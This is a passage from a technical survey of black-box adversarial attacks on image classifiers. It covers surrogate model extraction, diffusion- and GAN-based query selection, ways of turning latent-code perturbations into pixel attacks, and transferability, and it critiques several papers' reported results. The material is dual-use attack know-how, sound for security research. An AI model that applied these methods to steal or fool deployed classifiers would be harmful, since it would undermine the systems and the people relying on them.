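The same work includes an extraction test in which the encoder cannot be the problem, because the attacker can submit codes directly to the predictor. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, tested a privacy system that the paper introduces. Its users encode their data on their own machines and send only the codes to the predictor. The encoder learns mainly from the prediction task, and many of the codes have just two numbers. The attacker sends 500 codes and trains a surrogate on the predictor's outputs.

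Samuelson measured the match between the target's outputs Oᵢ and the surrogate's outputs Ôᵢ with

R² = 1 − Σ‖Oᵢ − Ôᵢ‖² / Σ‖Oᵢ − Ō‖²

where Ō is the target's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average output scores 0. Only three of the eight datasets contain images, and they had the lowest scores: 0.38 for MNIST, 0.45 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.17 for CBIS-DDSM, a collection of mammograms. The other five, which include house sales and credit records, ranged from 0.69 to 1.00.

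The predictor computes its output from the code alone, so fidelity could in principle reach 100%. The low scores for images must come from too few queries, a poor choice of queries or the surrogate model. Short codes did not make extraction easy in these cases. Samuelson also attacked predictors protected by differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about individuals. Those predictors took the original features or noisy versions of them, and the scores for the three image datasets were higher, at 0.67, 0.56 and 0.98.

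R² is a poor measure of how often the labels match. Suppose a target with two equally common classes always gives 90% to one and 10% to the other, while the surrogate picks the same class every time but gives it only 60%. The labels always match, yet R² is 0.44. The low scores for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore don't rule out a surrogate that would be useful to an attacker. The scores also come from someone with an interest in showing that the system resists attack, although Samuelson argues that even a perfect copy of the predictor would not expose the encoder or the original data.

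### Surrogates that also model the images

Copying the encoder that did well on MNIST requires labels, but an attacker without them can use the target's answers instead. Moraffah, Sheth and Liu (2022) designed a variational surrogate that takes this approach in *Exploring the Target Distribution for Surrogate-Based Black-Box Attacks*. It learns the joint distribution of the target's inputs and outputs, and separates the class-dependent factors, which affect the target's answer, from those that do not. The attack changes the class-dependent factors directly instead of following the surrogate's gradient through the pixels.

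This addresses the weakness of reconstruction training, because the latent factors have to account for the target's labels as well as the image. But it loses the main saving of a fixed encoder. When Moraffah and Liu returned to the problem in 2024, they criticized the earlier method for needing too many queries.

Their later method, in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, models only images close to the target's decision boundaries. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator G takes random noise z and a class y. It is trained to produce realistic images whose top two class scores are nearly equal, and to spread the images of each class along the boundaries with all the other classes. The attacker cannot obtain gradients for this training from the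 target, so they come from an ordinary pixel surrogate trained on the target's outputs.

To attack an image x, the method searches for the noise that makes the generator's output most like x,

z* = argmin_z ‖ G(z, y) − x ‖

and repeats this for every class y except the true one. The closest result becomes the adversarial example, provided it falls within the perturbation budget. The target receives no queries during this search.

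Moraffah and Liu tested the attack on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each method could use up to one million queries for training. The results below are for untargeted attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, scores | CIFAR-100, labels |
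|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of images near the boundary (2024) | 92.3% | 88.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Variational surrogate (2022) | 80.1% | 81.2% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| Best pixel surrogate trained on generated images | 75.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 18.1% | 18.5% | 22.3% | 21.1% |

Targeted attacks were harder. Against the same two models, the 2024 method succeeded 62.4% and 59.5% of the time with scores, compared with 47.8% and 39.7% for the variational surrogate.

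Moraffah and Liu also ran PGD on an ordinary surrogate trained on their generator's images, to check that the gain did not simply come from better training images. PGD succeeded 73.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, well below the generative attack's rate. However, they report the same PGD figures in a second comparison with different target networks, so at least one set is probably mislabelled. They also say their attack takes a single step, compared with 200 or more for the other attacks, but that count leaves out the search for z*.

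These results suggest that a surrogate can benefit from modelling images along with labels. They do not show that compression helped, and none of the methods in the table has a fixed encoder. The budget was a million queries, so the results also do not show how the methods would compare with only a few thousand.

### Choosing queries in latent space

Latent codes can also help an attacker who trains an ordinary pixel surrogate, by supplying better images to send to the target. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) starts with no images. It prompts Stable Diffusion with each class name, but many of the resulting pictures look nothing like the target's training data. To filter them, the attacker sends each picture to the target with and without slight noise, and keeps it if the output barely changes, because it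 then probably resembles the training images. Ten pictures per class are enough, and collecting them for CIFAR-10 took 389 queries when the target returned scores and 269 when it returned labels.

The attacker then encodes these pictures and alters the codes by shifting, rotating or cropping the grid, adding noise, or mixing two codes from the same class. Stable Diffusion generates a new picture guided by each altered code. It filled in the gaps left by changes to the codes, but reproduced the blank areas when the same changes were made to pixels. The attacker queries the target with the new pictures and trains a ResNet-34 on their pixels.

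Shao and colleagues allowed 500,000 queries for CIFAR-10, one million for CIFAR-100 and three million for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They report attack success but not fidelity. Untargeted PGD examples fooled a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 90.29% of the time, compared with 78.99% for the best competing method, and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 97.82% of the time, compared with 44.44%. The success rate was higher on CIFAR-100 partly because the attack changed the images more. The changes had an average Euclidean length of 4.32 on CIFAR-100, or about 20/255 per colour value, and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, or about 4/255.

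Altering the codes accounts for most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, with an iterated form of FGSM, a surrogate trained on pictures generated from class names alone gave a success rate of 60.85%. Training on the filtered pictures raised this to 65.51%, and adding the altered codes raised it to 97.59%.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), a January preprint, searches Stable Diffusion's latent space more actively. It uses Bayesian optimization to look for codes whose decoded images give the target's class scores the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To keep the search manageable, it searches over short vectors, which a random matrix expands into full-length codes. It generates slight variations of each promising code, decodes them all and sends the images to the target. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 that takes pixels, and the target is a ResNet-34.

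Thesia and Suthar do report fidelity. The table shows their results when the target returns only labels, alongside those of the best of the three competing methods at the largest budget. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, and STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | Best competitor at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
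| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 86.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 71.4% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% | 55.0% |

DiMEx leads on every dataset at 2,000 and 10,000 queries, but at least one competitor overtakes it on four of the five by 100,000. The competitors include methods that train a GAN from scratch and waste their early queries on noise, which matters less as the query budget grows. The label-only results are also hard to reconcile with the method as described, because a label alone has zero entropy whatever the image, so the search would have nothing to maximize.

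Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate without a search. They generated 200,000 pictures per dataset from prompts such as "a photo of a [class name]", shrank them to the target's image size, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class named in the prompt. For CIFAR-10, this surrogate was 80.6% accurate before any queries to the target. Sending 5,000 of the pictures to the target and training on its labels raised accuracy only to 81.51%. They give 87% elsewhere for the same number of queries, but the lower figure fits better with the 84.22% they report for 10,000 queries. Without the initial training on the prompts' classes, accuracy was 47.9%.

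Raising the query budget from 10,000 to 200,000 increased the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68.79% to 99.32%, but increased accuracy only from 84.22% to 87.8%. With 150,000 queries and a maximum change of 8/255, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.68% when the target returned scores and 70.79% when it returned labels.

This surrogate's fidelity was at least 75.4% after 5,000 queries, while DiMEx reached 68.9% with 10,000. Both studies used a ResNet-18 to imitate a ResNet-34 that returned only labels. Knowing the class names and pretraining on a large set of pictures seems to have helped more than choosing queries carefully. Real images may help even more. The MixMatch surrogate reached 88.79% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries, compared with 83.1% for DiMEx with 100,000, although the targets differed and the MixMatch attacker had the target's own training images.

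The attacker could also use these generated pictures to train a latent-space surrogate, and would only need to encode them and fit g to the target outputs already collected. But g would then learn how the target responds to generated pictures, so the attacker would need to check separately how closely it matches the target on real photographs.

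## Turning an attack on codes into an image

The target accepts images, so an attacker has to turn a promising change to a latent code into a change to pixels. The attacker can pass the surrogate's gradient back through the encoder and change the pixels directly, or alter the code, decode it and submit the result. A third option is to decode both the original and altered codes and add only the difference between the two decoded images to the original image. The choice affects how much the image has to change, how easily the attacker can keep to a perturbation budget, and how much of the measured success comes from the attack itself.

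### A worked example

Suppose an image has only four values, each expressed as a deviation from its average over many images. The target gives one label when the score

w · x = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

is above zero and another label when it is below. The autoencoder keeps the first two values and drops the others, so E(x) = (x₁, x₂) and D(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0, 0). It therefore discards x₃, which matters most to the target.

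The attacker queries the target for scores and fits a linear surrogate to them by least squares. If the four values are uncorrelated across images, x₃ and x₄ act as noise that the surrogate can't predict from the codes, and it learns g(z) = z₁ + 0.5z₂, which has the right weights for the two values it receives.

To change the label of any image with a score of 1, the attacker has to lower the score by 1. The shortest change in the Euclidean norm runs along w and has length 1/‖w‖ = 1/√6.25 = 0.40. The surrogate gives only the direction (1, 0.5, 0, 0), and lowering the score by 1 along it takes a change of length 1/√1.25 = 0.894. In the maximum-change norm, the best attack shifts all four values by 0.222, while the surrogate's attack has to shift two of them by 0.667.

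The Euclidean penalty depends on how much of w's squared length the code covers. Here the first two weights account for 1.25 of 6.25, or 20%, so the step is 1/√0.20 = 2.24 times as long as the best one. A Stable Diffusion code has 1/48 as many values as its image. If a target's gradient pointed in a random direction, such a code would cover about 1/48 of the gradient's squared length, and the step would be roughly 6.9 times as long as the best one. Real targets and encoders both respond to the structure of images, so the actual penalty could be quite different.

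### Passing the gradient through the encoder

The attacker can run FGSM or PGD on the whole surrogate, S(x) = g(E(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ S(x) = J_E(x)ᵀ ∇g(z)

where J_E, the encoder's Jacobian, has a row for each of the k code numbers and a column for each of the n pixel values. The product is a weighted sum of the k rows, so the gradient lies in a space of at most k dimensions. In the example it is always (1, 0.5, 0, 0), and the attack never touches x₃ or x₄.

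For a real encoder, this limit applies to each gradient but may not apply to the finished perturbation. The Jacobian of a nonlinear encoder changes from image to image, so successive PGD steps lie in different k-dimensional spaces, and their sum need not lie in any one of them. The sign step in FGSM and PGD can also take the perturbation out of these spaces. If a code number equals 0.9 times one pixel plus 0.1 times another, its gradient is nine times larger for the first pixel, but a sign step changes both pixels by the same amount. The finished perturbation can therefore contain fine patterns that the decoder would never produce.

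Most early experience with this approach comes from white-box attacks on autoencoders themselves. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes a search for a small pixel distortion that makes an image's code match another image's. Trying to match the decoder's output directly had only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues later got output matching to work, although each step of their search runs both the encoder and the decoder. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) still rated matching the codes as the most effective attack known. Its version also penalizes the Euclidean length of the distortion, and in one example the autoencoder reconstructs a distorted picture of the actor Hugh Jackman as the editor Anna Wintour.

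These attacks work because a small change in pixels can move a code a long way. This makes it easy to change the label a latent-space surrogate assigns, but the change may exploit a quirk of the encoder and so fail against the target, which does not use that encoder.

### Decoding the altered code

The attacker can instead search in the latent space, moving from z to a code z′ that g labels differently, and submit

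x′ = D(z′)

With a latent-space surrogate, the search is very cheap. The attacker encodes the image once, follows the gradient of g and decodes once at the end. Goldwasser and Hooker use the same idea with a classifier that takes pixels, so each of their steps has to pass through the decoder:

z ← z + η ∇_z f(D(z))

Here η is the step size and f is the classifier they want to explain. They repeat the step until f reaches a chosen output, without limiting how much the image changes. This works for explaining f, but an adversarial example has to stay close to the original image.

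The drawback is that D(z′) lacks everything the autoencoder discarded, including detail in parts of the picture that the attack had no reason to change. For example, the image x = (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.0, but its reconstruction, (1, 1, 0, 0), has a score of 1.5. Decoding makes the attack harder here because the lost values had lowered the score. The attacker needs a code step of 1.5/√1.25 = 1.342, which leads to z′ = (−0.2, 0.4). The submitted image, (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0), is 1.517 away from the original because the lost detail adds to the change in the code. Measuring from the reconstruction instead would give only 1.342.

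In return, the surrogate can be more reliable on decoded images. In the example, g matches the target's score exactly on every decoded image, since x₃ and x₄ are always zero. On the original image, it gives 1.5 instead of the correct 1.0. With real networks the match would be less exact, because blur or other marks from the decoder may affect the target's output.

A real decoder may also fail to produce an image that matches the altered code. The attacker can test for this without any queries by encoding D(z′) again and checking whether g still gives the new label. The digits that Kos and colleagues tried to turn into fours failed a similar check.

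### Adding only the decoded difference

The third method keeps the original image and adds the change that the decoder makes:

x′ = x + D(z′) − D(z)

The formula can also be written as D(z′) + (x − D(z)), which is the decoded image with the lost detail added back. If the attacker does not change the code, x′ equals x. For the image (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), a code change of (−0.8, −0.4) gives (0.2, 0.6, −0.5, 0.5), which has a score of zero. This moves the image by 0.894, compared with 1.517 for plain decoding.

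That is also the distance needed when the gradient goes through the encoder. The two methods agree here because the decoder's Jacobian is the transpose of the encoder's, as in principal component analysis. In most trained autoencoders, the two methods would give different perturbations. The encoder's Jacobian describes which pixel changes would move the code, while the decoder's describes how the image changes when the code moves.

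*LatentPoison* shows early images of the decoded difference, made by subtracting a face's reconstruction from the face decoded from its tampered code. The receiver in that attack sees the whole decoded face, so there was no reason to add the difference to the original photograph.

This method restores detail from the original image. If the new code moves the edge of an object, D(z′) shows the edge in its new position, but x − D(z) still contains fine detail from its old position. The method should therefore work best for small changes. Some pixel values in x′ may also fall outside the valid range, so the attacker has to clip them.

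With any of these methods, the attacker must decide when to stop. The surrogate's score for (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) is 1.5, so an attacker who adds decoded differences until the surrogate's label changes will move the image by 1.342 and lower the target's score to −0.5. An attacker with spare queries could send the target a few intermediate images and stop at about 0.894, where the target's label changes.

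### Enforcing a budget in pixels

A step of a given length in latent space has no fixed size in pixels, partly because the units of a code are arbitrary. If the encoder in the example multiplied every code by ten and the decoder divided by ten, the images would be unchanged, but the code step of 0.894 would become 8.94. Fixing the units would not be enough, because a nonlinear decoder stretches some directions more than others. For a small step δ,

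D(z + δ) − D(z) ≈ J_D(z) δ

and the length of the result depends both on the direction of δ and on the starting code z. One step might shift the colour of a whole sky, and another of the same length might alter a few blades of grass.

*Latent Magic* (2023) attacks images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. It compares a PGD attack that changes pixel values by at most 16 with a latent attack that changes code values by at most 0.82. These limits are not comparable because they apply to different quantities, and *Latent Magic* proposes a new metric for attacks of this kind.

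An attacker with a pixel budget has to measure the change after decoding. When the gradient goes through the encoder, the perturbation is already in pixels, and PGD's usual projection enforces the budget exactly. The budget is harder to enforce when the attacker changes the code and then decodes it. Shaar and colleagues point out that clipping a code does not correspond to any limit on pixels, and that clipping the decoded image and encoding it again would disturb the code, so they penalize excess pixel changes instead of forbidding them. An attacker could also clip the image once, at the end, and check that it still fools the surrogate.

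Clipping cannot fully solve the problem if reconstruction takes up most of the budget. For the image (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), the lost detail alone amounts to a change of 0.707. With a Euclidean budget of 0.894, this leaves √(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.548 for the code change, because the two changes are at right angles. That lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.89, so the label stays the same. Adding the decoded difference instead brings the score to zero with the same budget. The attacker can also easily shrink this difference until it fits.

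### Plain reconstruction as a baseline

Decoding can also make an attack look better than it is. The image (−1, 0.5, 1, −0.25) has a score of −1 + 0.25 + 2 − 0.25 = 1.0, the same as the first image. Its reconstruction is (−1, 0.5, 0, 0), with a score of −0.75, so the target's label flips without any attack. A study that submitted only decoded images would count this one as a success.

The table compares the two images. For each method, the last four rows give the smallest Euclidean change that brings the target's score to zero or below.

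| | (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5, 1, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Target's score after plain reconstruction | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Change caused by plain reconstruction | 0.707 | 1.031 |
| Best possible attack | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient through the encoder | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Decoding an altered code | 1.517 | 1.031, with the code unaltered |
| Adding the decoded difference | 0.894 | 0.894 |

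For the second image, the surrogate's score is also −0.75, so its label differs from the target's before the attack begins. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate gives a new label would stop immediately. The target would still mislabel the submitted image with plain decoding, but with the other two methods the attacker would submit the original image and fail.

A success rate for decoded images therefore means little unless the study also reports how often the target mislabels images reconstructed without an attack. Shaar and colleagues measured this for their attack, which uses a pixel surrogate, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Passing the images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with no attack gave an average success rate of 10.2% across the classifiers they tested, compared with 89.9% for the full attack crafted on ResNet-50. If the attack's successes include every image that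 is mislabeled after reconstruction alone, its success rate on the remaining images is (89.9 − 10.2)/(100 − 10.2), or 88.8%. The correction is small because the attack is so strong, but it would cut a raw success rate of 20% to 10.9%.

Reconstruction also changed the pictures considerably. Shaar and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.98 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 5% of the brightness range, or 13/255. They intended the attack to change no pixel by more than 16/255. Reconstruction errors tend to concentrate at edges and in fine texture, so reconstruction alone probably pushed some pixels past that limit in most photographs.

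Adding the decoded difference avoids the need for this baseline, because an unaltered code returns the original image.

### Latent Geometric Chords

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the decoded difference in a black-box attack. The attack has no surrogate and searches the latent space using only the labels that the target returns. The results are therefore evidence about how to build the image, not about whether a classifier trained on codes would find the right code.

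The attack encodes the original image as z and moves away from it in a random direction until the target mislabels x + D(z′) − D(z). A binary search then finds a code z_b close to the point where the label changes. To decide where to go next, the attack makes N small random changes uᵢ to z_b, builds an image from each and queries the target. It estimates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary as

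(1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ uᵢ

where φᵢ is 1 if the target mislabels the image and −1 if it does not. The first round uses 30 of these queries, and the number grows with the square root of the round.

The attack finds the next boundary point by searching along a semicircle that runs from z to z_b and bends towards the estimated direction. It repeatedly halves the arc until it finds where the label changes. *CGBA* (2023) introduced this search for attacks on pixels. Every other point on the arc is closer to z than z_b is, so the distance from z never grows from one round to the next. Khine and colleagues describe this as a guaranteed reduction in the size of the perturbation, but in their version the guarantee covers distance between codes, and a smaller change to the code can still decode to a larger change in pixels.

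For targeted attacks, the search has to start from an image that the target already gives the chosen label. Khine and colleagues found that adding the detail left over from the original photograph distorted this image's content, so they subtract that detail before encoding the image. Adding the detail back then roughly cancels the subtraction. If the target still gives the wrong label, they adjust the code for up to 50 steps, following the gradient of a cross-entropy loss. They do not say which model provides this gradient. A target that returns only labels cannot provide it, so some of the targeted attacks may have used a second classifier or more access than the setting allows.

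Khine and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers and two classifiers of Places365, a collection of scene photographs, using 200 images or image pairs for each type of attack. They also attacked a ResNet-18 that recognizes the identity or gender of faces from CelebAMask-HQ. They used the main autoencoder, which was trained on ImageNet, for all three collections without retraining it.

Two measures show how similar the attacked images are to the originals. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the responses of a trained vision network, and is 0 for identical images. According to the paper's abstract, SSIM exceeds 0.99 and LPIPS is below 0.01 at 5,000 queries. The detailed results support the SSIM figure for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and Places365, where SSIM ranged from 0.992 to 0.996, but LPIPS on the same images was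 between 0.010 and 0.019. LPIPS was below 0.01 at that budget only for face identity, at 0.0068. Targeted attacks on the ImageNet and Places365 classifiers changed the images more, with SSIM between 0.906 and 0.967 and LPIPS between 0.058 and 0.144.

The attack ends on an image that the target has mislabelled, so the main result is how small the change is. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the change after 10,000 queries, next to the best result from four label-only attacks on pixels: HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, *CGBA* and its variant CGBA-H.

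| Target | Untargeted, Khine and colleagues | Untargeted, best pixel attack | Targeted, Khine and colleagues | Targeted, best pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 2.40 | 5.80 | 10.19 | 28.35 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 2.39 | 5.92 | 9.50 | 27.83 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.38 | 4.66 | 12.85 | 21.63 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 2.32 | 3.25 | 8.80 | 18.54 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.08 | 2.29 | 10.00 | 17.30 |
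| ViT, ImageNet | 3.10 | 1.71 | 6.34 | 10.72 |
| ViT with adversarial training, ImageNet | 3.30 | 2.84 | 17.13 | 24.61 |

For these images, a Euclidean size of 2.38 is about 1.6/255 per colour value. The latent attack made smaller changes than the pixel attacks in every targeted test, but larger ones in three of the seven untargeted tests. On the ordinary ViT, its images scored slightly better on SSIM, at 0.996 against 0.993 for *CGBA*, even though the Euclidean change was nearly twice as large.

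Khine and colleagues also claim a sixfold reduction in the size of targeted perturbations on ResNet-50. This compares their 12.85 with 77.88 for CGBA, but the paper *CGBA* recommends CGBA-H for targeted attacks. Compared with HopSkipJump, the best pixel attack in this test, the reduction is 1.7-fold.

The evidence on robust models comes from a single network, a vision transformer with adversarial training. Untargeted attacks reached an SSIM of 0.993 and an LPIPS of 0.012 after 5,000 queries. The median Euclidean change after 10,000 queries was 1.66, compared with 2.88 for the ordinary ViT. For *CGBA*, a pixel attack, the median was also slightly smaller, at 1.34 compared with 1.40. For the typical image, then, this model was no harder to fool than an undefended one, even with *CGBA*. Targeted attacks were harder, with the average change rising from 6.34 to 17.13.

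To test the effect of the decoded difference, Khine and colleagues submitted D(z′) instead. The resulting pictures were blurred and had distorted colours. They show examples but do not report query counts or perturbation sizes, so the comparison supports the claim about image quality but does not show whether the search became faster. Their comparison with Latent-HSJA, an earlier label-only attack that submits decoded faces, also favours the decoded difference, but that attack uses a different generator and search.

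### The claim about dimensions

Khine and colleagues give a second reason for using decoded differences. A decoder with k inputs can produce a set of images M with at most k dimensions, which may contain no adversarial example close to the original. They argue that differences between decoded images span up to 2k dimensions, which gives the search more room. Their theorem concerns the set of all such differences,

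C = { D(a) − D(b) : a and b are any two codes }

and states that if the decoder is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its output can change, then C has a Hausdorff dimension of at most 2k. The Hausdorff dimension extends the ordinary notion of dimension to irregular sets. The proof is short: a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of a set, so M has at most k dimensions, and adding two such sets gives at most k + k.

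The theorem is correct, but it doesn't describe the attack. The attack works on one image at a time, so b is always the code of that image, and only a varies. The images it can reach are

x − D(z) + D(a), for any code a

The first two terms are fixed, so this is the set M, shifted. Shifting a set does not change its dimension, and clipping pixel values to the valid range can't raise it, so the dimension is still at most k. Khine and colleagues fix z at the start of their algorithm but do not discuss how this affects the dimension.

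For example, suppose the code is a single number, an angle, and the decoder turns it into a point on a circle, so k is 1. The differences between all pairs of points on the circle fill a disc, which has two dimensions. If one of the two points is fixed, the differences form only another circle, which has one dimension.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so even when both codes vary, it does not show that the dimension grows. In the linear example, the decoded images form the plane (z₁, z₂, 0, 0), and the differences between them lie in the same plane, so C has two dimensions, not four. For one of the autoencoders that Khine and colleagues tried, the limit rules nothing out. The public code they cite, *Auto-Encoder trained on ImageNet*, includes a ResNet-50 version that turns the 150,528 values of an image into a grid of 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. Twice that is 200,704, which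 is more than the number of values in the image.

The linear example suggests a simpler explanation for the small perturbations. For the image (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), plain decoding can reach only the plane where x₃ and x₄ are zero, and every point on that plane is at least 0.707 from the original. Adding the decoded difference to the image gives a parallel plane, (z₁, z₂, −0.5, 0.5), that passes through the original. The search still has the same number of directions, but the changes can now be arbitrarily small.

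## Why an attack on the surrogate may fool the target

The argument for attacking through an autoencoder starts from the idea that two classifiers trained for the same task rely on many of the same features, so a change to an image that raises one classifier's loss should usually raise the other's. But classifiers also respond differently to fine detail, and an attack on pixels can exploit detail that misleads only the surrogate. Because an autoencoder discards much of this detail, a perturbation made through its codes should consist mainly of changes that affect both classifiers, and so should transfer more often.

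Every step of this argument is open to objection. The most serious objection is that the target may rely on detail that the autoencoder discards.

### How much the target's loss rises

For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by about ∇L_T · δ, where ∇L_T is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image. An attacker who cannot see this gradient follows the surrogate's gradient, ∇L_S, instead. Under a Euclidean budget ε, the perturbation is δ = ε ∇L_S / ‖∇L_S‖, and the target's loss rises by

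L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ ε · ‖∇L_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the cosine is 1. If it is 0.25, the attacker needs four times the budget for the same rise in loss, and if the gradients are at right angles, the attack has no first-order effect on the target.

Even a small cosine can be useful. Two random directions in the space of 224-by-224 colour photographs typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.1 is nearly 40 times as large.

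*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lists gradient alignment and the size of the target's gradient among the conditions that explain transfer, and connects gradient size to the complexity of the target model. Gradient size can also explain why attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Swapping surrogate and target leaves the angle between their gradients unchanged but changes the gradient norm in the formula, which is always the target's. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) points out that earlier researchers had found different success rates after such swaps, which is hard to explain by similarity between the models alone.

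The formula describes a single small step. Over many steps, both gradients change direction, and the attack can keep raising the surrogate's loss after the target's loss has stopped rising. This may be why, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, iterated FGSM transferred to VGG-16 less often than single-step FGSM.

### Two surrogates that differ only in their starting weights

High fidelity does not guarantee that gradients align, because two models can give the same labels to ordinary images and still have different boundaries around them. Katzir and Elovici tested how much this matters when the surrogate and target are as similar as an attacker could hope for. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They used each surrogate to make 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 images, with identical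 attack settings.

They then compared matching pairs of adversarial examples on every target. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome 80% of the time in untargeted attacks and 82% of the time in targeted ones. However, many of the examples fooled none of the targets, and when the researchers left those out, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

The attack was a version of HopSkipJump that stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to defeat it. Untargeted examples fooled an average of 36% of the targets, well below the rates that recent attacks report. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks transfer on average today. But it suggests that an attacker cannot rely on a surrogate to predict which individual images will transfer, even when the two models share an architecture and training data. A latent-space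 surrogate usually differs much more from its target.

Some images were much easier to attack than others. In a similar experiment on MNIST, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among perturbations of the same digit and 0.18 across all perturbations of all digits. An attacker who can choose the image may gain more from that choice than from a better surrogate.

### When removing detail helps

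Ordinary classifiers seem to use fine detail. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared two versions of the network DenseNet-121 on a photograph of an ostrich, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The normally trained version relied strongly on feather texture and patches of background, while a version trained on adversarial examples relied more on the head, body and legs. This is only an illustration, but it supports the idea that if the surrogate depends on texture, the target may too.

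Whether compression helps depends on how far the two models agree about the detail that it removes. Suppose an autoencoder keeps coarse features and drops fine ones, and split each model's gradient into a coarse part and a fine part at right angles to it. If the coarse part accounts for 36% of the squared length in both models, and the fine part for 64%, then

cos θ = 0.36c + 0.64f

where c is the cosine between the two coarse parts and f the cosine between the two fine parts. An attack that follows only the coarse part of the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.6c with the target's full gradient.

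Let c be 0.5. If the models use unrelated detail, f is 0, so the surrogate's full gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the target's gradient, and its coarse part alone has a similarity of 0.30. Removing the detail makes the attack two-thirds stronger for the same perturbation budget, because the perturbation no longer includes detail that doesn't affect the target. If f is 0.3, the full gradient has a similarity of 0.37, so removing the detail weakens the attack. It makes no difference when f is about 0.19.

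Because the target relies on fine detail in both cases, the coarse attack's cosine can't exceed 0.6, even if the coarse parts match perfectly. But compression makes the attack worse than an ordinary pixel attack only if the pixel surrogate would have used enough of the fine detail that the target uses.

Models with similar designs are more likely to share detail. Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on normally trained models transferred well to larger models in the same family, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. If the argument is right, compression should help more when the surrogate and target have different architectures than when they are closely related.

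### Latent Transfer Attack

Latent Transfer Attack, which Shaar and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most direct test of whether perturbations made through a decoder transfer better. It uses pixel surrogates trained on ImageNet and does not query the target while crafting an image.

The attack encodes a 256-by-256 photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives a code of 4,096 numbers. It then adjusts the code z to minimize

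−meanₜ ℓ( f(t(D(z))), y ) + λ · meanᵢ max( 0, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε )

Here x′ is the decoded image D(z), f is the surrogate, y is the true label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and t is a random transformation of the image. The first term pushes up the surrogate's loss. The second, with weight λ = 10, penalizes changes in pixel values larger than ε = 16/255.

At each of 150 steps, the attack averages the loss over four random transformations. Each one resizes the decoded image to between 224 and 288 pixels across, using a randomly chosen interpolation method, and crops it close to the centre. Classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs, and without these transformations the perturbation might work only for one particular way of resizing and cropping. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the change in the code, z − E(x), with a small Gaussian filter to suppress local artefacts. After the last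 step, it decodes the code and submits the result.

Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their method with seven others. The table compares it with three of them, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and BFA change pixels to disrupt a network's internal features, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The last four classifiers are transformers, except for Visformer-S, a hybrid that Shaar and colleagues group with them.

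| Classifier | Latent Transfer Attack | P2FA | BFA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.3% | 98.8% | 94.1% | 51.0% |
| VGG-16 | 92.8% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 50.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.4% | 97.8% | 92.8% | 51.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.9% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 47.0% |
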